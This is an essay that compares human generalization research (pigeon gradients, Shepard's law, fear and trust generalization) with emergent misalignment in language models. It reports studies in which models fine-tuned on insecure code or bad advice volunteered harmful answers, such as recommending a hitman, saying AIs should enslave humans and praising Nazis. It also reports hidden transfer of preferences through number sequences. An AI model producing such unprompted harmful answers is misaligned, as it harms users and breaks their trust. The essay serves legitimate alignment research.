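# Stimulus generalization, halo effects and moral spillover as human analogues of value spread in trained networks

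## What value spread is and how a human analogy can be tested

Value spread occurs when training a learner on one thing changes how it evaluates or treats things the training did not cover. The learner can be an animal, a person or an artificial neural network. A child bitten by one dog may come to fear every dog on the street. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may recommend murder when giving marriage advice after further training only on computer code. Psychologists have studied such carry-over in animals and people for about a century. The language model experiments most relevant to this comparison date from 2025 and 2026, and it is an open question how much the older work could have helped anyone predict their results.

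### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known case in networks turned up by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues had trained models to write code with security holes because they wanted to know whether a model can describe behaviour it has recently learned. They also asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, as Betley recounts in a comment that the blog post *on emergent misalignment* reproduces. The models gave themselves low marks, and the team decided to check whether the marks were accurate. (A model is aligned, roughly, when it does what its developers and users want and avoids harming people. Misaligned conduct is harmful or deceptive conduct that nobody requested.)

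*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the full experiment. The researchers began with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant replies with code that contains a vulnerability, without comment or warning. The requests never mention security.

A language model is a neural network that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine how it does this. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the model gives more probability to the text in its examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Largely the same weights serve every topic, so fine-tuning a model on code can also change its output on other topics.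 Each input produces a pattern of activity inside the network, which is called the network's representation of that input.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, and did so in response to more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. Owain Evans, who supervised the research, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the model chose leading Nazis as guests for an imaginary dinner party and explained each choice in detail. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful conduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

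Betley and colleagues measured this by asking eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampling many answers to each. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for its agreement with human values. As they explain in their supplement, they counted answers below 30 as misaligned and discarded those too incoherent to assess. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, close to zero for weaker OpenAI models, and low for most open models.

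These percentages come from eight questions that the researchers selected, and a referee objected to this in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, an earlier title of the same paper. On 48 further questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the referee put the rate at around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The researchers replied with higher figures for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact size of the effect matters little, since it varies with the model and the question and they aimed to show that the effect exists. The reply is adequate for that aim, but anyone comparing networks with people also needs to know where the spread is large and where it is small.

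Control experiments narrow down the cause. Betley and colleagues trained other copies to answer the same kind of request with secure code, and the misalignment did not appear. It was also mostly absent when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. The team also tested "jailbroken" models, which they had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models helped with harmful requests but showed no comparable malice on innocent ones. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but volunteered harmful answers to ordinary questions, so their training had done something other than remove a safeguard.

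The effect does not depend on code. The team had GPT-4o continue sequences of numbers under an instruction to be evil and misaligned, then deleted the instruction and kept the 14,927 sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Fine-tuning on these also produced misaligned answers, most strongly when the test question had the same layout as the training examples. Sequences that GPT-4o wrote without the instruction, or under an instruction to be helpful, had almost no such effect. Other groups soon found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned.

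Betley and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to predict text but had received none of the safety training that companies give their products. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it too gave misaligned answers, which suggests that the fine-tuning does more than reverse safety training. The result is somewhat unclear because the model answered everything in code. The researchers therefore had to embed their questions in a programming task, and they concede that the line between insecure code and misaligned content is blurred in that setting.

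### Why researchers want a predictor

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, cite a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Pre-registered means that the researchers fixed the survey's plan before they collected answers. Evans described the procedure when the finding first came out, as quoted in *on emergent misalignment*. Researchers who did not know the outcome read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

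The survey is modest evidence. Evans later called it a "little survey", and rating an item on a list as surprising is easier than producing a forecast unaided. If anything, the easier task makes the respondents' failure stronger evidence, since they had the correct answer in front of them. Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had implied this kind of generalization beforehand.

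Many people found the result obvious afterwards. One of the Nature referees thought it unsurprising because earlier work had traced refusals in language models to a single direction in their internal activity, so a narrow dataset could switch refusal off everywhere. The researchers replied that declining a harmful request and giving a harmful answer to an innocent one are different behaviours. The jailbroken models support this distinction. They had lost their refusals without becoming broadly malicious, so the referee's explanation fits a related phenomenon rather than this one.

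Human analogies can be misused in the same way. Within days of the announcement, commentators were comparing the models to rebellious teenagers and to people who do wrong because it is wrong. These comparisons may be apt, but they were made after the result was known, and human psychology is varied enough to offer a parallel for almost any outcome. If the model had become unusually kind after writing insecure code, commentators could have compared it to a person who feels guilty.

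An analogy should therefore be judged by how well it forecasts compared with other methods. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes several ways to predict misalignment from training data before a model is fine-tuned. The simplest gives the available information to a language model and asks it for a single probability. Another adds the results of weaker models that received the same training, and a third asks the model that is about to be trained. A human pattern that predicts no better than these methods may still interest psychologists, but it is of little use to a developer.

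### Three human patterns

In stimulus generalization, a response learned to one stimulus also appears with similar stimuli, usually more weakly the less similar they are. A pigeon that has earned food by pecking at a yellow-green light will also peck at a slightly greener one, but hardly at all at a red one. Of the human and animal patterns, this is the closest to fine-tuning in procedure, because in both, repeated training changes the learner, which is then tested on new items.

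The halo effect is the influence of a general impression, or of a judgment about one trait, on judgments of other traits. A manager who likes an employee may rate that employee's work as more accurate than it is. The effect concerns how people judge others, but a model that writes insecure code is not rating anyone. Applying the halo effect to networks therefore requires assuming that some general good-or-bad quality inside the network affects its conduct as well as its assessments.

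Research on how one moral act affects the next has found two opposite patterns. In one, people behave worse after a good act (moral licensing), as when someone who has just given to charity feels free to skip a tedious favour, and better after a bad act (moral compensation). In the other, called consistency, good acts lead to more good acts and bad acts to more bad ones. A theory that allowed either result whenever convenient would predict nothing, so the useful findings in this literature are those that help establish when each pattern occurs.

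### Resemblance and shared cause

A human pattern can resemble value spread in networks even if the two have no common cause. The claim that they resemble each other is much weaker than the claim that they have a common cause, but the two claims are easily confused.

An animal's response may weaken as test items grow less like the trained one. The animal might be unable to tell neighbouring stimuli apart, or it might tell them apart but still respond because similar things have usually had similar consequences. The pattern alone does not distinguish these explanations, and a network could produce it for another reason, such as overlapping representations of two inputs.

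A dispute in the peer review file illustrates this. Betley and colleagues had proposed that the assistant's perceived intent in the training examples produces the misalignment, which would explain why the effect fades when the user asks for the insecure code. A referee called this an unjustified anthropomorphism. The harmless request might simply act as a strong contextual cue that overrides the generalization, without anything in the model that could properly be called perceiving deception. Both accounts fit the result of that control. The model resembles a person who judges an act by the reason for it on either account, but only on Betley and colleagues' account does the resemblance extend beyond behavior. They replied by citing later studies of internal activity, which had found features associated with a "toxic persona". Those studies help their case, but they are evidence about what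 changes in the network and provide little evidence about whether anything similar happens in people.

At least one kind of spread also has no human counterpart. Evans described to 80,000 Hours an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers with a possible link to owls and trained a second model on the rest, which came to prefer owls too. This worked when both models derived from the same original network but failed between a GPT model and a Llama model, which suggests that the numbers carried no meaning that any reader could pick up. The team found the same kind of transfer in tiny networks that recognize handwriting. Evans doubts that a person who developed a passion for owls would start choosing different numbers. Values can therefore spread in networks through mechanisms that people lack, and similar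 behaviour alone cannot show which mechanism was involved.

A resemblance can be useful even without a common cause. If a human pattern reliably predicts how networks behave, a developer can use it as a rule of thumb within the range where someone has checked it. A common cause would justify more, because a remedy that works on that cause in people should then have a counterpart in networks, even if nobody has tried it yet.

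### Four tests

The direction of spread is the easiest thing to check. Moral compensation implies that training on bad conduct should improve other conduct. The insecure-code models got worse, so compensation fails in that case. The result doesn't distinguish between stimulus generalization, the halo effect and consistency, which all imply that other conduct should get worse. Training on good conduct is more informative, because licensing implies that other conduct should get worse and consistency implies that it should improve. Direction also needs checking one behaviour at a time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed, and that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in particular ones.

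The shape of the spread separates the patterns better. Stimulus generalization implies that spread should weaken with distance from the training examples. A pure halo effect implies roughly equal spread to any question that leaves room for a good or a bad answer, however remote the topic. The difficulty is defining distance without using the results. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far the representation of each test prompt lay from the average of the training prompts, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. Because they measured distance first, the results could have contradicted a prediction based on it. Nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 between distance and harm, where -1 would be a perfect inverse ordering.

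A good analogy should help us predict which small changes to the training examples will stop the spread and which will leave it intact. It should also help us predict which learners will show the effect. Emergent misalignment from insecure code is stronger in more capable models. Evans suggests this may be because weaker models don't detect what is wrong with giving a naive user code with a hidden vulnerability. Surface similarity alone gives no obvious reason to expect this difference.

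The remaining test is whether spread in networks responds to interventions as the human pattern does. This is the most direct test of a common cause, since it involves changing something, while the others rely mostly on observation. The obvious interventions are mixing good examples into the bad ones, retraining the model afterwards, and stopping training early. Early stopping looks unpromising. Betley and colleagues checked an open model every ten steps and found that its misalignment began to diverge from that of the secure-code version after about 40 steps, while its skill at the coding task was still improving. Stopping before the misalignment appeared would therefore have left the task only partly learned.

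This kind of test can easily mislead, as retraining experiments show. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. Most of that recovery turned out to come from a difference in response length between the two sets of training data. When the researchers matched the lengths but kept the content, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Anyone who had compared the first result to a person slipping back into good habits would have been explaining mostly an effect of response length.

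## How learned responses spread to similar things in animals and people

Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who trained dogs to salivate at signals for food, found that the dogs also salivated at signals that had never come before food. In one experiment, he showed a dog two luminous shapes and gave it food after the circle but not after the square. According to *SSCC TD*, a paper that simulates this experiment with a computer model of conditioning, the dog at first salivated at both shapes and, after enough training, only at the circle. Food had never followed the square, so the dog's early response to it must have come from what it had learned about the circle.

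Two shapes are too few to show how far a response spreads. To measure the spread, an experimenter needs a series of test items that differ from the trained one by known amounts, and a response that lasts long enough to measure with each item.

### Pigeons and coloured lights

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published the standard experiment in 1956. They placed a pigeon in front of a small disc, called a key, lit from behind with light of a single wavelength. For one group this was 550 nanometres, which looks yellowish green to humans. (Visible light runs from violet at about 400 nanometres to red at about 700.) Pecking the key brought food only occasionally, at unpredictable intervals. Pigeons trained this way keep pecking for a long time after the food stops, while pigeons fed for every peck soon give up. Guttman and Kalish could therefore turn off the food, show each bird many wavelengths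 in random order, and count its pecks at each, which gave them a full curve of pecks against wavelength from a single bird.

Pigeons trained to peck at light of one wavelength pecked fastest at that wavelength and more slowly at wavelengths on either side. A difference of a few tens of nanometres brought the rate close to zero. Plotting the pecking rate against wavelength gives a generalization gradient, a curve that shows how a learned response weakens as a test item grows less like the trained one. Tufts University, which has redrawn the curve for the birds trained at 550 nanometres, describes it as one of the first obtained from pigeons.

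Guttman and Kalish also asked whether pigeons generalize only because they confuse similar colours. If so, gradients should be broad in parts of the spectrum where pigeons have trouble telling neighbouring colours apart, and narrow where they tell them apart easily. The gradients of groups trained on different wavelengths did not follow this pattern. This suggests that the birds were pecking at some colours they could distinguish from the trained one, although the comparison was limited by the measurements of pigeon colour vision available at the time.

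More training can strengthen a response without spreading it more widely. Hearst and Koresko (1968) trained pigeons to peck at a vertical line for different numbers of sessions and then tested them with tilted lines. Longer training raised the rate of pecking and made the gradient steeper. Some of that steepening may simply reflect the higher rate. If training doubles the response to every line, the drop from the peak to its neighbour also doubles in pecks per minute, although the neighbour still draws the same share of the peak response. An experimenter who measured only the response to the neighbour would see it grow and might wrongly conclude that the spread had widened.

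The steepening doesn't always occur. In *Generalization gradients obtained after continuous reinforcement of an operant response*, pigeons got food for every peck at a vertical line, and groups given 60, 150 and 300 rewards did not differ significantly in the slope of their gradients or in how much they pecked during the test. The reward schedule may explain the different result, or 300 rewards may be too few to steepen the gradient. Neither experiment supports the idea that overtraining flattens the gradient.

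### Shepard's law

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed an explanation for the gradient in 1987 and restated it in Shepard (1994), *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*. He started from the fact that things come in kinds whose members share important properties. A bird that has eaten one good berry knows that the berry belongs to some set of good berries, but not how large that set is. On this view, a learner generalizes because it judges that two things may be of the same kind, even when it can tell them apart. Green and red apples, for example, are easy to distinguish, but both are edible.

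The law follows from this idea, and the derivation is easiest to see when items differ along one dimension. Suppose the trained item is at zero on a line and a new item is at distance d. The items that share the trained item's consequence occupy a stretch of length s that covers zero, but the learner does not know where the stretch lies. Its left end could be anywhere between −s and 0, a range of length s. For the stretch to cover the new item as well, its left end must lie between d − s and 0, a range of length s − d. The chance that the new item shares the consequence is therefore (s − d)/s if s is larger than d, and zero otherwise. For example, a stretch 30 units long has a two-thirds chance of covering a new item 10 units from the trained one.

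The learner doesn't know s either, so it must average over all possible sizes, weighting each by its probability p(s):

g(d) = ∫ p(s) × (s − d)/s ds, with s running from d to infinity.

Here g(d) is the strength of generalization at distance d. What remains is to choose p(s). Suppose the learner knows only the average length of such stretches, 1/m. The distribution that assumes nothing further (the "maximum entropy" distribution) is then m × exp(−ms), in which short stretches are more common than long ones. But a long stretch is more likely than a short one to cover any given point, in proportion to its length. Once the learner knows that the stretch covers the trained item, it should multiply the probability of each length by s, which gives p(s) = m² × s × exp(−ms). Put into the formula, the s in front cancels the s underneath:

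g(d) = m² × ∫ (s − d) × exp(−ms) ds = exp(−md).

Substituting u = s − d takes a factor exp(−md) outside the integral, and the remaining integral equals 1/m². Generalization therefore falls exponentially with distance, so each further step of the same length reduces it by the same proportion. If stretches are 20 units long on average, m is 0.05, and an item 10 units away has a 61% chance of sharing the consequence. The chance falls to 37% at 20 units, 14% at 40 and 5% at 60.

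The result hardly depends on the particular p(s), so the derivation does not rely on choosing a convenient function. Shepard found that any distribution with a finite average gives a curve that falls steeply at first and then levels off, and that any reasonable one gives a nearly exponential curve.

In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan (1991) built a small artificial network that works this way. It has 20 input units, one for each of 20 stimuli along a line, such as tones of rising pitch. Above these are layers of hidden units, which respond to a few neighbouring stimuli in the low layers and to a wide range in the high layers, so each hidden unit stands for one possible region. When a reward follows a response to one stimulus, the connections from every active unit to that response grow stronger. A different stimulus then produces the response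 to the extent that it activates the same units. More training multiplied the whole curve by a common factor, which is the arithmetical steepening described above.

Shepard and Kannappan, however, built the exponential into their simulation by making the connections to the hidden units weaken exponentially from each layer to the next. The simulation shows how overlapping representations can produce a gradient, but it gives no reason to expect an exponential one from a network that forms its own connections.

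### Distance in the mind

Shepard's law uses psychological distance rather than physical distance. Red and violet light lie at opposite ends of the visible range of wavelengths, yet people see them as more similar to each other than to green. A response learned to an upright rectangle generalizes more to a rectangle turned by 90 degrees than to one turned by somewhat less. A law that measured distance in nanometres of wavelength or degrees of rotation would fail in both cases.

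Shepard recovered the psychological distances with multidimensional scaling, which places items as points in a space with as few dimensions as possible while ensuring that generalization always decreases with distance. When he applied it to people's judgments of the similarity of 14 spectral colours, the colours fell on a circle, much like Newton's colour wheel. The pigeon data covered too narrow a range of wavelengths to show a circle, but gave a similar result on a smaller scale. Shepard used five overlapping gradients to set a new wavelength scale, stretched in some places and squeezed in others. As Tufts University illustrates, two of the gradients have rather different shapes when drawn against wavelength but nearly the same shape on the new scale.

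The scaling method requires only that the curve falls with distance, and leaves open whether the fall is straight, S-shaped or exponential. The exponential shape is therefore not built in, even though the distances come from the same generalization data that the law is meant to explain. Shepard reports that exponential curves with one adjustable number, the slope, fitted both the pigeon and the human data, along with gradients for other sights and sounds. Ken Cheng (2000) also found exponential gradients in honeybees when he tested how readily they looked for sugar water at some distance from where they had found it.

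In 1988, Daniel Ennis objected that experiments by Robert Nosofsky contained several exceptions to Shepard's law. Shepard replied that those experiments concerned the exact location of individual stimuli in psychological space, whereas his law concerns the region that shares a consequence. The reply is fair, but it narrows the law's scope. When a learner has trouble telling two items apart, the confusion also makes responses spread, and generalization need not fall off exponentially.

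The derivation also assumes that responses generalize equally in both directions along a dimension, but in animals they often do not. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach a panel of a certain length went more readily to longer panels than to shorter ones. They responded more strongly to a panel twice as long than to the one they had trained with. This happened without discrimination training, which can also shift the peak of a gradient. McClay (2020), in *Generalization of conditioned fear along a dimension*, distinguishes generalization by similarity, as with shapes and colours, from generalization by intensity, as with brightness and loudness. When a dimension runs from less to more, a stimulus more extreme than the trained one may draw the strongest response.

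### What several examples add

Shepard's theory describes a learner who has met a single item. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it in 2001 to learners who have met several. Peterson and Griffiths (2017) describe and test this extension in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*. In the extended theory, a hypothesis h is any set of items that might share the consequence, and |h| is the number of items in it. The learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. The chance that a new item shares the consequence is the total updated probability of all the hypotheses that include it.

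The new assumption is that someone drew the examples at random from the true set. If that set is h, with |h| items, each particular item had a chance of 1/|h| of being drawn, and n examples together had a chance of (1/|h|) to the power n. This gives the size principle, by which small sets that fit the examples gain probability relative to larger ones, and gain more with each example.

In a hypothetical forest, 10 of the 100 kinds of mushroom have red caps. A cautious visitor thinks it 20 times more likely that all the kinds are poisonous than that only the red ones are. A guide then picks a poisonous mushroom at random, and it is red. A red pick is ten times more likely if only the red kinds are poisonous, so the odds that all are poisonous fall from 20:1 to 2:1, and the visitor gives a brown mushroom a 67% chance of being poisonous. Three red picks in a row would be very unlikely if every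 kind were poisonous, so after two more random picks, both red, the odds are 50:1 that only the red kinds are, and the brown mushroom's chance of being poisonous falls to 2%.

This reasoning depends heavily on the mushrooms being chosen at random. If the guide had walked only where red mushrooms grow, we could infer little about brown ones from three red ones. Peterson and Griffiths explain that Daniel Navarro and Amy Perfors showed in 2010 that the same weighting can arise without random sampling, if a learner prefers features when the things that have them closely resemble one another.

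Peterson and Griffiths tested the size principle more directly than earlier researchers had. They treated each feature of an object, such as having wings, as a hypothesis that picks out a set of objects. Under the principle, two objects should seem more alike if they share a rare feature than if they share a common one. The researchers calculated how much weight each shared feature must carry to reproduce people's ratings of how similar pairs of objects are, and compared the weights with the number of objects that have each feature. The average correlation was −0.43 across 15 categories of words and −0.63 across 17 further sets of word ratings. It was about −0.42 for five sets of 120 photographs, with features taken from an image-recognition network.

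The correlation was negative in 36 of the 37 sets, as the principle requires. But the correlations were mostly moderate (a perfect fit would be −1), and some of the strongest in the second group rest on only two or three features. These ratings test only the weighting of small sets. The theory also implies that generalization tightens with more examples, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths had compared with human judgments separately.

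The size principle makes the insecure-code result harder to explain. Six thousand examples, all of them code, should favour a narrow hypothesis, such as "write insecure code on request", over a broad one, such as "behave badly". They would soon outweigh even a strong initial leaning towards the broad hypothesis, because the evidence for the narrow one multiplies with every example. A learner that followed the principle should have misbehaved only when writing code.

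### Fear that follows categories

A pigeon's pecking is weak evidence of whether it likes green light. Fear is closer to an evaluation, and psychologists have studied its spread in people since 1920, when John Watson and Rosalie Rayner struck a steel bar behind an infant known as Little Albert whenever he was shown a white rat. After seven such pairings he cried at the rat even without the noise, and he later shied away from a rabbit, a dog and a fur coat. The experiment involved only one child and did not produce a gradient showing how fear varied with similarity to the rat.

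Learned responses can spread between things that look alike, such as furry animals. Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2012) tested whether they also spread within a category when visible resemblance can explain much less. They showed people pictures of animals and tools. For some participants a mild electric shock often followed the animals and never the tools, and for others it was the reverse. Each picture appeared only once, so no single picture could become a signal for the shock. Participants still came to expect shocks from new members of the category paired with shocks, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, increased when they saw them.

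Shepard's derivation does not quite cover this case. It assumes that a kind forms a connected region, so that one apple could change gradually into any other and remain an apple at every step. Shepard doubted that this holds for broader categories such as furniture, since there may be no series of pieces of furniture that leads from a sofa to a floor lamp. "Animal" seems to be another such category. His theory also has a version for separate features, in which distance depends on how many features differ. That version could fit the result if being an animal counts as a feature, but distance would then depend on what the person knows as well as on what the person sees.

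Knowledge about categories also makes learned responses spread more readily in one direction than the other. Dunsmoor and Murphy (2014) found that fear learned from typical members of a category spread to unusual ones, but fear learned from unusual members did not spread to typical ones. Distance alone cannot explain this, because the distance between a typical animal and an unusual one is the same in both directions. The difference makes sense if people treat a typical member as evidence about the whole category and an unusual one as evidence mainly about itself.

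The severity of the outcome also affects how far a learned response spreads. In rats, stronger shocks produce fear that is less specific to the cue that came before them, but researchers had usually measured this with a single additional cue, which cannot show a gradient. Dunsmoor, Kroes and colleagues (2017) therefore tested people on a range of stimuli and found that a more intense shock widened the gradient. Longer training, by contrast, raised and steepened the pigeons' curves.

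Fear that spreads to harmless things is characteristic of post-traumatic stress disorder and other anxiety disorders, as Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) point out in *Fear Generalization and Anxiety*. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask whether people with these disorders confuse stimuli or overextend what they have learned. Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018) addressed this question in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* with two groups of volunteers, of 26 and 482 people, who learned to avoid unpleasant outcomes. They fitted learning models to the volunteers' choices and found that two processes contributed to generalization. One was perceptual and came from uncertainty about which cue was present. In the other, learned value passed to a similar cue that the person could tell apart from the original. The distinction that Guttman and Kalish tried to draw with pigeons thus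 holds in people, though the evidence comes from a statistical model rather than a direct measurement.

### Trust in strangers

FeldmanHall, Dunsmoor and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus generalization as a mechanism for learning to trust*, applied the same framework to a moral judgment. Their participants played a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to give a partner. The money then grows, and the partner can share the proceeds or keep them. Each participant played repeatedly with three partners, one highly trustworthy, one somewhat trustworthy and one highly untrustworthy. The participants then chose partners for a second game from a set of strangers. The researchers had blended each stranger's face, in varying proportions, with the face of one of the three earlier partners, without telling the participants.

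People preferred strangers who resembled the trustworthy partner and avoided those who resembled the untrustworthy one. Both tendencies faded towards a neutral baseline as the blend contained less of the familiar face, so trust and distrust each had a gradient like the pigeons'. The researchers found the same gradients in a second group, whose brain activity they recorded. Participants extended their judgments to similar faces simply because they could see the resemblance, although nothing in the first game had suggested that people who look alike are similarly honest.

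The recordings provide some evidence about how this happened. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the more closely a participant's brain activity while judging a stranger matched the activity from learning about the untrustworthy player, the more often the participant refused to trust the stranger. Some similarity in activity would arise from vision alone, because a blended face looks like its original. The link with refusals is more informative, but it is still a correlation.

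FeldmanHall emphasizes distrust in describing the results: people avoided strangers who bore only a slight resemblance to someone who had cheated them. Activity in the amygdala, a brain region important in emotional learning, also tracked increasing untrustworthiness in particular. An older experiment with monkeys is consistent with this. Hearst (1962) trained them, in the presence of a bright light, to press a lever to avoid shocks and to pull a chain for food, then varied the brightness. The food response fell off much more steeply than the shock-avoidance response, and rats showed the same pattern.

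This does not show that bad always spreads further than good. A shock and a food pellet differ in intensity as well as in whether they are pleasant, and Dunsmoor and Kroes's result shows that intensity alone can widen a gradient. Mistakes also have different consequences. A monkey that pulls the chain in the wrong light wastes a little effort, while one that fails to press the lever gets a shock. A participant who passes over an honest stranger can choose another, but one who trusts a cheat loses the money. It may therefore be sensible for a learner to avoid widely and approach narrowly, even if it judges similarity the same way in both cases.

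## Whether value spread in networks follows similarity

Animals and people extend what they have learned about one thing to others that resemble it. Whether a neural network does the same depends on what counts as resemblance for a network. One answer comes from a short calculation of how training on one input changes the output for any other.

### One small training step

Suppose a network produces a single number f(x) for an input x, such as how strongly it favours a certain answer. A loss function L measures how wrong that number is. In each training step, every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

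change in weights = −η × ∂L/∂f(x) × ∇f(x).

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size. The term ∂L/∂f(x) is the rate at which the loss grows as the output grows, so it is negative when the output is too low and zero when the output is right. The gradient ∇f(x) has one entry for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which f(x) changes as that weight changes.

The network uses the same weights to compute its output for another input, x'. To find how much that output changes, we multiply the change in each weight by that weight's effect on f(x') and add up the results:

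change in f(x') ≈ −η × K(x, x') × ∂L/∂f(x).

K(x, x') is the dot product of the two gradients, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is large and positive when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, close to zero when they depend on different weights, and negative when the weight changes that raise one output lower the other. The formula is approximate because it treats each weight's effect as constant during the step, which is nearly true only for small steps.

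Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the same relationship for networks that output probabilities, and interprets K as a measure of similarity between examples. This version has an extra factor because probabilities must add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. Language models produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula only to the first token of an answer.

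Spread in the formula also depends on the network's error on x. If the network already gets x right, ∂L/∂f(x) is close to zero, so training on x causes almost no spread, however similar x' is. K is symmetric, so if the errors are equal, a step on x changes the output for x' exactly as much as a step on x' would change the output for x. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry of this kind for single training steps. In people, fear learned from typical animals spread to unusual ones but not the other way round. A network could show the same one-way pattern, but only if the errors were unequal or the asymmetry built up over many steps.

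### What happens when a network merges two concepts

The simplest network multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose item A has the features (1, 1, 0) and item B has (1, 0, 1), so they share only the first feature. All the weights start at zero, and we train the network until its output for A is 1. The gradient of A's output is A's list of features, so each step raises the first two weights equally and leaves the third alone. Training ends with the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the output for B is 0.5, even though we never trained the network on B. K gives the same answer, because it is 1 between A and B and 2 between A and itself, so B's output moves half as far as A's at every step.

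Now suppose that the network encodes both A and B as (1, 1, 0). Any value it learns for one then applies in full to the other, so training A to 1 also raises B to 1. If A is code that harms its user and B is advice that harms its user, a network that represents both only as "harming the user" cannot learn different values for the two. Later training can separate them only if it changes the encoding.

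Merging can also be partial. If the shared feature is three times as strong as the separate ones, so that A is (3, 1, 0) and B is (3, 0, 1), B's value rises to 0.9. An untrained item can also end up with a higher value than the trained one. If A is (1, 1, 0) and B is (3, 0, 1), B's value rises to 1.5, because B has more of the shared feature. The rats that learned to approach a panel of one length and then preferred longer panels showed a similar effect. K depends on how strong the features are as well as on which ones the two items share, so it is not quite the opposite of distance.

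### How well the starting gradients predict spread

The example keeps the features fixed, but a network with many layers can change its features during training. K can then change too, as Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) explain in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*. It stays almost constant in very wide networks that learn in very small steps. The formula may suit fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model and may not move far from it. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that penalizing movement away from the original weights can keep fine-tuning in the range where K stays constant. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, Ren and Sutherland found in 2024 that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned.

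Insecure code is a harder test. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples matched the gradients of those answers. If similar gradients explain the spread, the insecure examples should match better than the secure ones.

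In the misaligned models, the gradients of insecure code matched those of harmful answers better than the gradients of secure code did. A randomly chosen insecure example matched better than a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers repeated the measurement on the same models as they were before fine-tuning, the figures were 55% and 43%. The original Mistral model's gradients therefore did not indicate that insecure code would lead to harmful answers. Most of the connection appeared during training, which is a problem for forecasting because only the original model is available beforehand.

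This suggests that K changes too much in this case for its starting value to be a good guide. It doesn't refute the formula, which covers one step at a time. A slight initial advantage like Qwen's could also add up over thousands of examples, and the researchers used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of layers.

The starting gradients were more useful for ordinary training data. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in a public fine-tuning dataset by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, using a small model that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. They removed the 20% that matched best and fine-tuned other models on the rest. An automated attack then got harmful answers from a small Llama model 30% of the time, compared with 38% when the model had been trained on the full dataset. When they instead removed the 20% that another language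 model rated least safe, the rate was 39%. Because the researchers changed the training data, this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that gradient similarity identifies examples with harmful effects elsewhere. However, removing 40% by gradient similarity brought the rate back up to 39%.

### Distance before training

Comparing gradients takes a lot of computation because they cover every weight in a network. Comparing the network's internal activity takes less. For the weights that lead directly to an output, the gradient is the activity that feeds into them, so their contribution to K is the dot product of the two inputs' activity patterns. Inputs with similar representations should therefore affect each other more.

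To test this, Li and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a small model could answer harmfully when told to be evil. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded the activity in its middle layers at the last token of each prompt and measured how far it was from the average activity for the training prompts. They defined distance as 1 minus the cosine, which measures whether two patterns point in the same direction, regardless of their strength. After fine-tuning the model, they had GPT-5.4 score its answers for harm from 0 to 100. They did this for 12 combinations of model and training data, covering insecure code and bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice.

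After fine-tuning, distance and harm had the mean rank correlation of -0.73 already mentioned. In the same models before fine-tuning, it was only about -0.07. Fine-tuning must therefore have created the pattern, because the nearest prompts were not simply the ones that draw bad answers from any model.

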